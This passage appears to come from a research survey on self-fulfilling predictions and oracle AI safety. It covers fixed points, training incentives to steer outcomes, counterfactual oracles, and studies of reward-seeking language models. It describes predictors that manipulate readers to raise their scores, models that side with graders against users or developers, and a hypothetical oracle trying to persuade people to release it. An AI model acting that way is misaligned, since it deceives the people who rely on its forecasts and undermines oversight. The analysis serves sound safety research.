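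Economists ran into a related problem in the 1980s with "sunspot" equilibria, which *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* describes as a return of the questions that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had raised. In these models, an economy can have several self-consistent states, and an otherwise irrelevant signal can select one of them because people expect it to. A forecast that everyone reads could select a state in the same way.

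#### Selection for predictability without an optimiser

Another objection is that the choice among fixed points may be less arbitrary than it seems. A person might often ask a system what they will do next, and tend to follow the answer if it is clear enough to act on. At first the system predicts the person's habits. Some predictions also work well as suggestions, so they come true more often, and the system learns to repeat them. The person's behavior then becomes more regular, which makes those predictions more accurate. Although the system treats every outcome as fixed when it updates, the system and the person together select for predictable behavior.

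Chance variation can have a similar effect. Suppose the newspaper adjusts its forecast after every bank, with the same step size each time. The forecast never settles completely, because each run or quiet month moves it a little. These random movements are largest when outcomes are most uncertain. A single yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points when the true chance is 50%, but only 30 points when it is 10% or 90%. Other things being equal, chance is therefore more likely to push the learner away from an unpredictable fixed point, so over a long period the learner will spend more time at predictable ones.

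This tendency weakens the claim that a stop-gradient learner is neutral about predictability, but it is much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation. It can favor only fixed points that the learner happens to come across, and other features of the map can outweigh it. In the bank example, 10% and 90% are equally predictable, but the tipping point is 50 points from 10% and only 30 from 90%, and the pull back towards 90% is weaker. Chance would dislodge the learner from 90% more easily, so in the long run it would favor the calm outcome, 10%. Developers can also shrink the learner's steps over time, which eventually stops the forecast from wandering.

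The tendency would be more worrying in a predictor that foresaw how the person would adapt. It could immediately predict the regular behavior that months of interaction would have produced. The selection would then happen inside the predictor's computation, where people would have less chance to notice it and stop.

### Using predictors only where one good fixed point exists

The most cautious response is to consult a predictor only where it has only one fixed point and that point is desirable, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest. Starting points, forged forecasts and chance would then make no lasting difference, provided the training procedure converges.

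Without knowing f, it is hard to establish that no other fixed point exists. A newspaper that has settled at 10% knows only that 10% is a fixed point. If it tried slightly different forecasts, such as 8% and 12%, it would find a slope of about 0.4. If it then assumed that the slope was the same everywhere, it would conclude that influence was weak and 10% was the only fixed point. To discover the tipping point by experiment, it would have to publish forecasts of around 60%, and a forecast slightly above that could start the panic it was trying to rule out.

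Developers can sometimes avoid the experiment by limiting what the system may report. If the newspaper never published a forecast above 50%, 10% would be the only fixed point left, and retraining would lead there from any permitted forecast. A forged report of 65% would also be easier to recognise. But the cap would prevent an honest warning if a bank became so weak for other reasons that a run was likely whatever the newspaper published.

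In other cases, knowing about the readers can replace knowing the whole map. If only a small fraction of depositors read the newspaper and the others don't copy them, the forecast can change the chance of a run only by a limited amount. We have no such bound for an oracle that most of the world consults.

### Stable models can be too hard to find

When predictions strongly influence outcomes and the model has many parameters, finding even one stable model can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which researchers know no efficient general method. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game is among the hardest problems in the class.

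Their construction is short. A model is a list of numbers x, the data are a list z, and the loss is half the squared distance between them, so the best fit to any data is x = z. The researchers then let the data respond to the model as

z = (1 − λ)x + λT(x),

where T is a map whose fixed points are hard to find. If λ is small, each refit moves the model only slightly, and ρ stays close to 1. But a model is stable exactly when x = T(x), so finding a stable model means solving the original hard problem.

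The precision required determines how close ρ is to 1 when the problem becomes hard. For an error tolerance of 0.001, there are hard cases with ρ no higher than about 1.07, even if the data respond linearly to the model. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about the problem by refitting to the data needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

These results describe worst cases, and the difficulty depends on the number of parameters. For a single probability such as the newspaper's, repeatedly halving an interval quickly finds a fixed point if f is known. Aiming for optimality instead doesn't avoid the difficulty. For classifiers that people can game by changing their data, the same researchers prove that finding even a locally optimal model is hard, in a different sense. The results still make it harder to rely on a single good fixed point, because a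 developer who can't find one stable model of a complex system would struggle to check that all of them are acceptable.

### What randomised mixtures give up

Much of the difficulty goes away if the developer draws a model at random from a collection instead of deploying a single one. Perdomo had shown this for yes-or-no outcomes when predictions affect only the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the result to models that affect the data in any way. The mixture is stable if its average loss is no higher than the loss any single model would have had on the same pooled data.

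A developer can build such a mixture with a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that its average loss over time will approach or beat that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent has this guarantee for convex losses, where the loss curve never bends downwards. The developer deploys each successive model, records the resulting data, and then draws at random from all the models deployed. This works because the guarantee holds even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data, so it also holds however people react to each model.

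Early versions of the method needed many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly d log(1/α), where d is the number of parameters and α is the error tolerance. Each deployment shows which direction lowers the loss, so the algorithm can discard a large part of the remaining possibilities. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when α is small, no method can use much fewer deployments in the worst case.

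The guarantee requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, and the researchers give a non-convex example in which no mixture is even close to stable. The losses of large neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the theorem does not cover them.

The larger problem for the safety argument is that the forecasts in a stable mixture need not be honest, because the mixture only has to do well on average. Farina and Perdomo illustrate their method with an event that always happens if the forecast is 50% or less and never happens if it is higher, so no single forecast is stable. If a learner always forecasts the average of all past outcomes, its forecast approaches 50% and the event happens half the time. The resulting mixture is stable in the limit, but almost every forecast is wrong by about 50 points. Anyone who knew the cut-off could tell from the forecast whether the event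 would happen.

Mixtures can even include forecasts that an optimiser would choose. Suppose the newspaper announces 0% for a randomly chosen half of the banks and 100% for the rest. Runs follow at 8.1% of the first group and 94.6% of the second, and the average squared loss is about 0.07. On these outcomes, a rival that must give every bank the same forecast does best with 51%, for a loss of about 0.25. The mixture therefore passes the test for stability, although both forecasts are false and one of them is the performatively optimal report.

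Gradient descent would not normally produce this mixture in the bank example, because it settles at 10% or 90%. But a developer who selected systems only for low regret against fixed rivals would reward the mixture. Oesterheld and colleagues' version of regret would detect it, because that version compares each report with the probability that followed. Developers who want honest forecasts should therefore check the accuracy of each forecast in the mixture separately.

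In their paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo introduce a slightly stricter condition, which their algorithm meets. It rules out mixtures in which the high forecasts are too high and the low ones too low, so the newspaper's false forecasts would not meet it. If ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in a mixture that meets this condition is also a stable model, and the developer can deploy it without randomizing. With stronger influence, the developer may have to keep the mixture.

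A mixture that forecasts 10% for half of the banks and 90% for the other half passes even the stricter test, because both forecasts are fixed points. Each forecast then matches the bank's actual risk, but a coin toss decides which banks get the 90% forecast that makes their depositors panic.

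## Whether capable predictors stay at stability or drift towards optimality

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a predictor aimed at stability keeps aiming at it. But its training method could unintentionally reward influence, or developers could keep whichever trained system scores best once deployed. The system could also learn a rule that fits its training data perfectly but exploits its influence once people start reading its forecasts.

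### One score, two answers

For the crowdfunding website, a forecast of 70% is a fixed point and a forecast of 100% is performatively optimal. Treutlein and Hudson explain that the training method determines which of the two a predictor reaches, and that differentiating the score on observed results leads to 70%.

Language models complicate this because they write their forecasts as text, and a developer can't raise the text "70%" by a tiny amount to see how the score changes. Developers often use policy gradients instead, which make the model more likely to repeat sampled reports that scored well. If π(p) is the probability that the model reports p, the average update is

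E[S(p, Y) ∇ log π(p)],

where Y is the result that followed the report and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. This equals the gradient of the model's expected score,

Σ π(p) S(p, f(p)),

summed over all possible reports. The influence map f appears here even though the developer never wrote it down, because each score comes from a result that the sampled report helped to produce.

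Suppose the website's model is equally likely to report 65% or 75%. When it reports 65%, campaigns succeed 67.5% of the time and its average quadratic score is 0.56. When it reports 75%, campaigns succeed 72.5% of the time and its average score is 0.60, so policy gradients make the 75% report more common. Differentiating the score on observed results would instead move a 75% forecast back towards 70%.

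A developer also ends up at 100% if they train a second network to estimate each report's average score and then publish the report with the highest estimate.

Reinforcement learning does not have to restore the incentive to steer. Treutlein and Hudson point to a technique called decoupled approval, which samples the action a system takes separately from the action its trainer evaluates. For the website, the model would draw two reports independently. The website would publish one, and the trainer would score the other against the result. Because the scored report did not affect the campaign, the model would get no reward for influencing it.

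Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, could have a similar effect by accident. It samples several answers to each question and rewards each answer for beating the group's average. Suppose the model drafts forecasts of 65% and 75% for one campaign, the website publishes one of them at random, and the trainer scores both against the same result. If the campaign's chance of success is q, the higher draft outscores the lower by 0.4q − 0.28 on average. This difference is 0.01 when the website publishes 75% and −0.01 when it publishes 65%, so neither draft gains overall. The published draft gets no credit for changing the campaign's chances, because the trainer scores both drafts under the changed chances.

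| Training method | Where the crowdfunding forecast ends up |
|---|---|
| Differentiate the score on each observed result | 70% |
| Policy gradients, with each report scored on the result it influenced | 100% |
| Learn the average score of each report and publish the best | 100% |
| Policy gradients, with one report published and another scored | 70% |
| Policy gradients on campaigns that had already ended | The share of those campaigns that succeeded |

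The score is the same in every row, so a developer who specifies "maximise a strictly proper score" has not yet chosen between stability and optimality.

### Language models trained to forecast

Developers now train language models to forecast using a kind of reinforcement learning that could reward influencing outcomes, but they mostly use questions whose outcomes the model can't influence. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they gave the model news headlines from before a random date while the market was open, and rewarded it with the negative of its squared error. In a second experiment they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw the questions in chronological order, but the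 events had already happened, so its forecasts could not change them and the policy gradient contained no reward for steering.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trains a forecaster that gathers its own evidence. It searches the web, reads pages and looks up financial data while working on each of more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with filters that hide anything published after the forecast date. Training reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast and improved its calibration by 30–40%. Because the questions had already resolved, training could not reward the forecaster for influencing outcomes, but it did shape the steps that led to each forecast. If a similar agent trained on live events and could post messages or place trades, the reward could reinforce those actions too.

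Predictors have also been trained live, on questions whose answers aren't yet known. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects questions every evening about events due to resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will be 84–85°F. The system stores the model's forecasts, then looks up the answers the following evening and calculates the rewards. Three open models improved over successive rounds. Because the results come after the forecasts, this kind of training could in principle reward a model for influencing the results. But a stored forecast doesn't affect the weather in Dallas. *FutureWorld* also scores several forecasts of the same question against one result, which would weaken the incentive to influence it if the trainer compares those forecasts with one another.

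These forecasters show that policy gradients can produce useful probability forecasts. But they are poor evidence for or against drift towards optimality, because they had no opportunity to learn that steering outcomes could increase their reward.

That could change for ordinary engineering reasons. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that a model may have already seen the answers to resolved questions in its pretraining data. Live questions prevent this leak, and Han and colleagues also value them because they let an agent keep learning as the world changes. A company would have the same reasons to train its model on the outcomes of forecasts it had published to millions of readers. That training could reward the model for influencing the outcomes, unless the method removed the credit for doing so.

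#### Extreme forecasts without steering

A forecaster can drift towards 0% or 100% during training without steering the outcome. Turtel and colleagues saw this drift on events that their model could not affect. When they used standard GRPO without safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%.

Turtel and colleagues attribute the extreme forecasts to how standard GRPO scales scores. It divides each answer's lead over the group average by the spread of scores in the group, which makes large and small errors count alike. Suppose an event has a 70% chance that no forecast can influence, and the model drafts two forecasts, 70% and 100%. The division always gives +1 to the forecast closer to the result and −1 to the other. The 100% forecast is closer whenever the event happens, so it gets the +1 70% of the time and training favors it. Its expected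 squared error is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the 70% forecast, but the division removes the size of the errors from the training signal. After Turtel and colleagues removed the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that overtraining on outcome rewards can also push forecasts to the extremes, and treats this as a likely sign that the model is not really searching and reasoning. So if the crowdfunding website's model started to forecast 100% for every promising campaign, its developers could not conclude from this alone that it had learned to exploit its readers. They would need to know whether its forecasts changed when its influence changed.

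### Selection outside the training run

Even when every update treats outcomes as fixed, a second process that chooses among learners may not. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search over training settings that ranks each setting by the total loss its learner accumulates. The search would favour settings that lead the learner to optimise its own effects, which would defeat the purpose of the stop-gradient even though it stays in place.

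Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this idea in very simple environments. They call an incentive hidden if it exists in the task but the learner behaves as if it did not, and they examined whether changes to the training procedure would reveal it.

In their supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best immediate prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the other number's variance from the next round's error. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

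Learners trained by plain gradient descent passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still trained in the same way, but many failed. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 got an easier task afterwards, so it ranked higher and was copied. Failures became more common when the population was larger or the replacements more frequent.

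The second test used reinforcement learning. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. Its objective counts only the current reward, so it should always defect. The plain learners again passed by defecting, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

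One explanation is that the outer process optimizes over a longer horizon than the learners do. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop of policy gradients, agents cooperated only if that loop added up rewards over more than one round. But population-based training revealed the incentive even when it acted after every round. The researchers suggest that this was due to a correlation between cooperating and performing well. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is now receiving the benefit.

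A control experiment supports this suggestion. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer loop and set to consider only the current round. It still failed in three of five runs, in which the agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because the agents usually repeated their previous action, most of the recorded cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of the recorded defection followed defection and earned −½. Cooperation therefore had the higher average reward, even though defecting was better after either action. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that setting a learner to ignore the future does not guarantee that it will.

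#### A recommender that changes its users

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. In it, showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders than ordinary training, and produced them sooner. But it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster.

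Population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did when the recommender's accuracy was low, and changed them more only when accuracy exceeded 60%. The researchers take this as a sign that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. This is the most direct experimental support for the worry that drift grows with capability. However, a recommender is also more accurate when its users are more predictable, so some recommenders may have passed 60% because they had already changed their users. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

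The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that sacrifices accuracy to make its environment easier then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so the sacrifice no longer helps it outrank the others. Context swapping returned the results of both simple tests to nearly the level of plain learners, although some small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the recommender.

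Later research on recommenders, including *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), addressed the same concern. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users' preferences drifted less once the selection rewarded something else, which is consistent with the 2020 experiments. Researchers wrote the rules of all these environments, so the results show what selection can do but not how strongly it acts on commercial systems.

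### Developers who keep whatever scores best

Population-based training automates what companies do by hand when they try several versions of a product and keep the best. Suppose the crowdfunding website has three versions of its model that forecast 68%, 70% and 72% for the same kind of campaign. If the developers test each version by publishing its forecasts, the average scores are 0.572, 0.580 and 0.588. They keep the 72% version, which exaggerates, build new variants of it, and repeat. If they instead score all three on campaigns for which the website published 70%, the accurate 70% version scores highest, with 0.580, and the other two get 0.579.

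Random variation in the live scores limits how fast this can happen. The developers would need about 18,000 campaigns per version for the live scores of the 70% and 72% versions to differ by two standard errors. To tell 70% from 100% with the same confidence, they would need only about 180 per version. Selection by live results therefore has little effect on small distortions at a small company, but a much stronger effect on large distortions or at a company with millions of users.

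Some developers may go further and aim for low performative risk. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that do this by following the gradient of performative risk, which leads them towards the optimum. Unlike retraining, these methods need an estimate or assumption about how people respond.

The same paper describes how an institution could steer people in a way that a check for stability would miss, by showing them one model and making its decisions with another. In the lending example, suppose the bank publishes one score, which applicants respond to, and uses a different score internally. If it published 100% for the x = +1 group and 0% for the x = −1 group, repayment would be 75% and 25%, and an internal model that forecasts those rates would have a loss of 0.1875. The performatively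 optimal model, which has to serve as both the published and the internal score, has a loss of 0.225. An auditor who examined only the internal model would find it perfectly calibrated, and refitting it to the latest data would change nothing.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that separating the two models in this way gives institutions lower risk than either standard target. They also find that users are still not protected enough when institutions count the deception as a cost to themselves, for instance because users might leave. The predictor has not drifted here, because the institution, not the predictor, optimises the published score.

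### What historical data cannot settle

The safest case so far seems to be a predictor trained only on past data, because no gradient rewards it for influence and no one selects it for its live performance. But Hudson and Treutlein point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such data don't determine what the predictor will do once people read its forecasts.

Suppose 60% of campaigns succeeded in the years before the website published any forecasts. A network trained on records from those years could have learned any of the following rules.

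| Rule | Report on old campaigns | Report once backers read it | Success rate that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Predict what will happen after people read the forecast | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Report whatever has the highest expected score | 60% | 100% | 85% |

The three rules differ only when the forecast affects the result, and the records contain no such case. All three therefore have the same loss on every old campaign, and more data of the same kind would not tell them apart.

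Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. They would much prefer a consequence-blind oracle but think it is unlikely to arise by default, and they say nobody knows how to structure training to make it more likely. The second rule in the table falls between the two, because it requires the network to predict how people will react, but not to favor one reaction over another.

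The ambiguity matters more for more capable predictors. A weak network that had learned the third rule would model its readers too poorly to apply it, and would keep reporting about 60%. A stronger one could infer from general knowledge that people respond to forecasts, even if its training had never rewarded that inference. Its behavior could then change without further training.

#### Is honest reporting simpler?

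Hudson and Treutlein argue that training may favor the second rule, simply reporting the estimate, over the third. Any good forecaster has to estimate probabilities, but one that maximises its expected score must also use those estimates to decide what to report. Under a strictly proper score, this extra step always returns the original estimate on historical data, so it adds work without improving the score.

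This argument is plausible for a network that has only learned to forecast. It is weaker for a general-purpose language model that has already spent much of its training finding high-scoring answers to other kinds of task, because such a model may need to learn little more to optimise its forecasts in the same way. How much easier honest reporting is then depends on what the model learned beforehand, which can't be determined from the forecasting data.

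### Myopia as the default

Another hope is that predictors will be myopic, considering each forecast in isolation. A non-myopic predictor might try to influence which questions people ask later. It would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions if it were maximising its total accuracy, or from no more questions at all if it were minimising its total error. Either objective could lead it to accept a worse score now in order to change the world in ways that improve its total later.

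Hudson and Treutlein consider myopia a plausible default. When a predictor learns from a fixed set of past questions, its answers don't affect later questions or their outcomes, so training never rewards it for giving up accuracy on one question to help with another. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues partly support this, since their plain learners ignored future benefits even when those benefits existed. But in the same experiments, an outer selection process could remove the myopia, and Q-learning sometimes failed to be myopic even without such a process. Hudson and Treutlein say that current methods can neither guarantee myopia nor check for it.

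Even perfect myopia would not keep a predictor at stability. In the crowdfunding example, forecasting 100% improves the score on that same question, so a myopic predictor that accounts for its effects would still do it. Myopia rules out long-term schemes to obtain easier questions, but the difference between stability and optimality arises within a single forecast.

Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to find this remaining influence less worrying. If an oracle predicts that people will do something and regret it, they will usually not do it, so the prediction fails. Forecasts that come true would therefore tend to describe results that look acceptable to the people who read them. Hudson and Treutlein also recognize exceptions such as the bank run, where each depositor who reads a forecast of 90% has good reason to withdraw, even though all of them would prefer that nobody did.

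It also matters whether a predictor tries to maximise the score it expects when it makes a forecast or the score it eventually receives. Both aims fit past data equally well, because the predictor never had a chance to act between the forecast and the result. Suppose a general assistant forecasts on Monday that a campaign will succeed, and on Wednesday the campaign's organiser asks it to improve their appeal to backers. If the assistant is maximising the eventual score, it has an incentive to make Monday's forecast come true, even if that forecast was an honest fixed point.

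### Copies of the same predictor

Predictors can also differ in what they count as their own influence. A causal reasoner considers only the effects of its own report, while an acausal reasoner also considers what its report implies about the reports of similar systems, such as copies of itself.

The difference could be large if many services used the same model. Suppose backers look at the average forecast of 100 websites, each running its own copy, and this average influences the campaign just as the single website's forecast did before. A one-point change in one copy's forecast then moves the campaign's chances by only 0.005 points. If all the copies reason causally and maximise the quadratic score, they report about 70.2%, which is almost the fixed point. If each copy instead expects the other 99 to match its report, it treats the combined influence as its own, and they all report 100%.

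Having many small forecasters therefore keeps forecasts close to a fixed point only if they don't reason as a group.

Acausal reasoning can also undo myopia. Hudson and Treutlein describe a myopic oracle that accepts a slightly worse forecast now because doing so is evidence that its past and future versions make similar sacrifices, some of which help with the current question. They hope that training will produce causal reasoners, since the oracle's predictions can't change the outcomes in historical data. But an acausal reasoner would notice this too and give the same answers on those data.

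No experiment here shows a forecaster reasoning in this way. The Q-learning agents failed in a similar but simpler way. They behaved as if cooperating now had caused the cooperation they were already benefiting from, but they did so because they averaged rewards that happened to be correlated, without any reasoning about copies.

### Evidence from reward-seeking models

Recent research on language models bears indirectly on whether a predictor would learn to report honestly or to maximise its score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as behavior that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking forecaster would have a reason to give the crowdfunding campaign 100% if it knew how its readers would respond and expected a grader to score the result.

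To measure the tendency, the researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents imply that graders reward a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The difference between how often the two copies use the style shows which side the model follows:

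grader gap = rate(grader wants it, authority does not) − rate(authority wants it, grader does not).

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to every authority. In a test of honesty, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise than the early version's did.

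The measurement also gave the expected results for models whose behaviour was already known. For example, the open model gpt-oss-120b's average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points after other researchers trained it to exploit flaws in its grading.

None of these tests involved forecasting, and no model could change an outcome by predicting it. The study shows that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader's preferences. For this to move a forecaster towards optimality, the model would still have to do the same when making probability forecasts, recognise its influence on readers, and believe that the resulting score counted. The finding is most relevant to forecasters built from language models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, and has little bearing on a network trained only to fit historical results.

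The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Differences in the amount or variety of training could explain this. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even if it is rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a formal way to measure the training pressures that make traits more or less common, and checks it on several training pipelines. Measurements of this kind could eventually replace arguments about which rule a forecaster is likely to learn, but they would have to include forecasting tasks in which influencing the outcome can increase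 reward.

Reward-seeking and myopia can also go together. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as seeking high reward in the current episode. If a forecaster's episode is a single question, such a system would not try to influence which questions come next, but it would still steer the answer to the current one.

A more direct experiment would train a model on resolved questions, tell it truthfully how readers respond to each possible forecast, and see whether it answers 70% or 100%. An answer of 100% would be strong evidence of drift if researchers had ruled out ordinary overconfidence by giving the model the same question without any readers. An answer of 70% would be harder to interpret, because a reward-seeking model might report honestly only while it believed the experimenters were grading its honesty. Researchers could check for this by giving two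 copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and comparing their forecasts. Højmark and colleagues used this method with coding style.

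## Other ways to prevent steering or to govern it

A predictor that aims at stability has to keep ignoring its own influence on outcomes, and developers can't yet be sure that a capable predictor will do so. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that depend less on that. Developers can hide some of the forecasts, make predictors compete, or let people decide openly what effects a forecast should have.

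### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. They propose a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. It works like this:

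1. Someone asks a question whose answer an automatic system can check later.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. This happens only rarely.
3. If the answer stays visible, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads it.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

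Let q₀ be the probability of the event when nobody reads the forecast. Only hidden forecasts earn a reward, so the oracle does best by maximising S(p, q₀). Since q₀ does not depend on p, a strictly proper score makes p = q₀ the best report.

Suppose the crowdfunding website hides one forecast in a hundred and scores the oracle only on those. If 60% of those campaigns succeed, the oracle reports 60%. The scored forecasts had no influence, so the steering term is absent under every training method, including policy gradients and a search over possible answers. A stop-gradient removes the term only under certain methods. Hiding forecasts no longer prevents steering if the hidden answers leak out or if the oracle can manipulate the automatic judge.

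The drawback is that the answer can become false once people read it. If a forecast of 60% is published, 65% of campaigns succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate the problem with a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company earns a fixed profit if its forecast is hidden, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if the forecast is public. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

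A stable forecast for the same company would be 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual forecast is less accurate but changes the company's profit by only 1.8, compared with 4.5 for the stable one.

Heitzig objects that people who have read an answer are no longer in the world it describes. How much this matters depends on what they need the answer for. A navigation app could show how long the side road would take if nobody saw the estimate. It would then display 15 minutes and cause the same traffic jam as before.

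For warnings, however, the counterfactual answer can be better. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people ask about future risks so that they can prevent what is predicted. In the sepsis example, 80% of patients develop low blood pressure without treatment and 20% with it. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 80%, so the clinicians treat every patient whose forecast they see. The stable mixture of forecasts left a third of the patients untreated.

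Hiding forecasts disadvantages the patients concerned, because nobody warns their clinicians. But their outcomes provide evidence that a stable model's records lack. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital would keep treating patients without a visible forecast. Among those with fast tumours, 40% would survive for six months, compared with 20% of similar patients whose forecasts the doctors saw. The hidden forecasts would amount to a small randomised trial, which would show that the model was doing harm. Someone would still have to look at the results, since the oracle would keep forecasting 40% and the hospital would keep withholding treatment.

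*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also describes a variant that hides answers only in the world model the system plans with. Nobody has to go without an answer, but the developers lose the real hidden cases they could have used to check the system's predictions.

### How fixed points come back

When the draw hides the answer to an important question, people will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts that this will happen, its answer will describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

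Hudson and Treutlein show that this can bring fixed points back. They imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle forecasting semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own public influence but has to account for the other's.

For example, suppose two websites forecast the same campaigns, and backers who can't see one forecast follow the other. If the first website publishes 60%, the second's best forecast is 65%. The first's best forecast is then 67.5%, and both approach the fixed point, 70%. Two newspapers forecasting bank runs in this way could settle at 10% or at 90%, even though each uses a counterfactual oracle.

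When forecasts are self-defeating, the two oracles may never agree. In the car park example, one could settle on 95% and the other on 5%. Each would be right whenever its own forecast was hidden, because drivers would then react to the other forecast and make it wrong.

Even a single oracle can run into this problem if it predicts a world where it does not exist. People in that world would want an answer too, so they might build another oracle. Having the oracle predict a world with no oracles at all would prevent this, but Hudson and Treutlein know of no way to train it to do so, since no real case could provide the data. Such a world might also be too different from ours for the predictions to be useful. It could still contain good research on AI alignment, but probably not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

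They add that an oracle predicting a counterfactual world may still take into account its effects on the real one. A person who says whether Harry Potter would beat Superman is describing a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress friends. Likewise, an oracle that understood its real position could choose its answer to a hypothetical question for the effects that answer would have. It would be safer if it didn't know that it existed, but this knowledge is hard to remove from a capable model, which might infer its own existence from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

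### Replacing the predictor's own forecast

A consequence-blind predictor could also predict a world identical to the real one except that a simpler forecast replaces its own. Hudson and Treutlein suggest using either a prior over the predictor's possible outputs or a simple oracle with fixed probabilities as the replacement. The predictor then has a single answer to find and doesn't need to search for a fixed point.

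If the crowdfunding website substitutes the old success rate of 60%, its predictor calculates the success rate after people read a forecast of 60%. It reports the result, 65%, and 67.5% of campaigns then succeed. The error is half that of the counterfactual oracle because the predictor accounts for one round of reactions.

In the bank example, the choice of substitute matters much more. A substitute of 10% produces a forecast of 10%, and one of 90% produces a forecast of 90%. Giving equal weight to every possible forecast produces a forecast of about 49%, after which 46% of the banks have runs. By choosing the substitute, the designers rather than the predictor decide whether there is a panic, which is an advantage if they realise they are deciding it. Hudson and Treutlein leave the choice of substitute open but warn that the predictor must not control it.

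### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It acknowledged that even a purely predictive system could in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. The more recent version by Bengio and colleagues deals with this by separating prediction from choice. A neural network, the Predictor, estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and ordinary code around it, the Scaffold, selects what to announce.

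The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Its training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that the developers may not reward, rank or select versions of it for what happens after people read its answers. This rules out picking the version with the lowest error in live use, because that selection could reintroduce steering even with an ordinary stop-gradient. The developers may add the observed effects of an announcement to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

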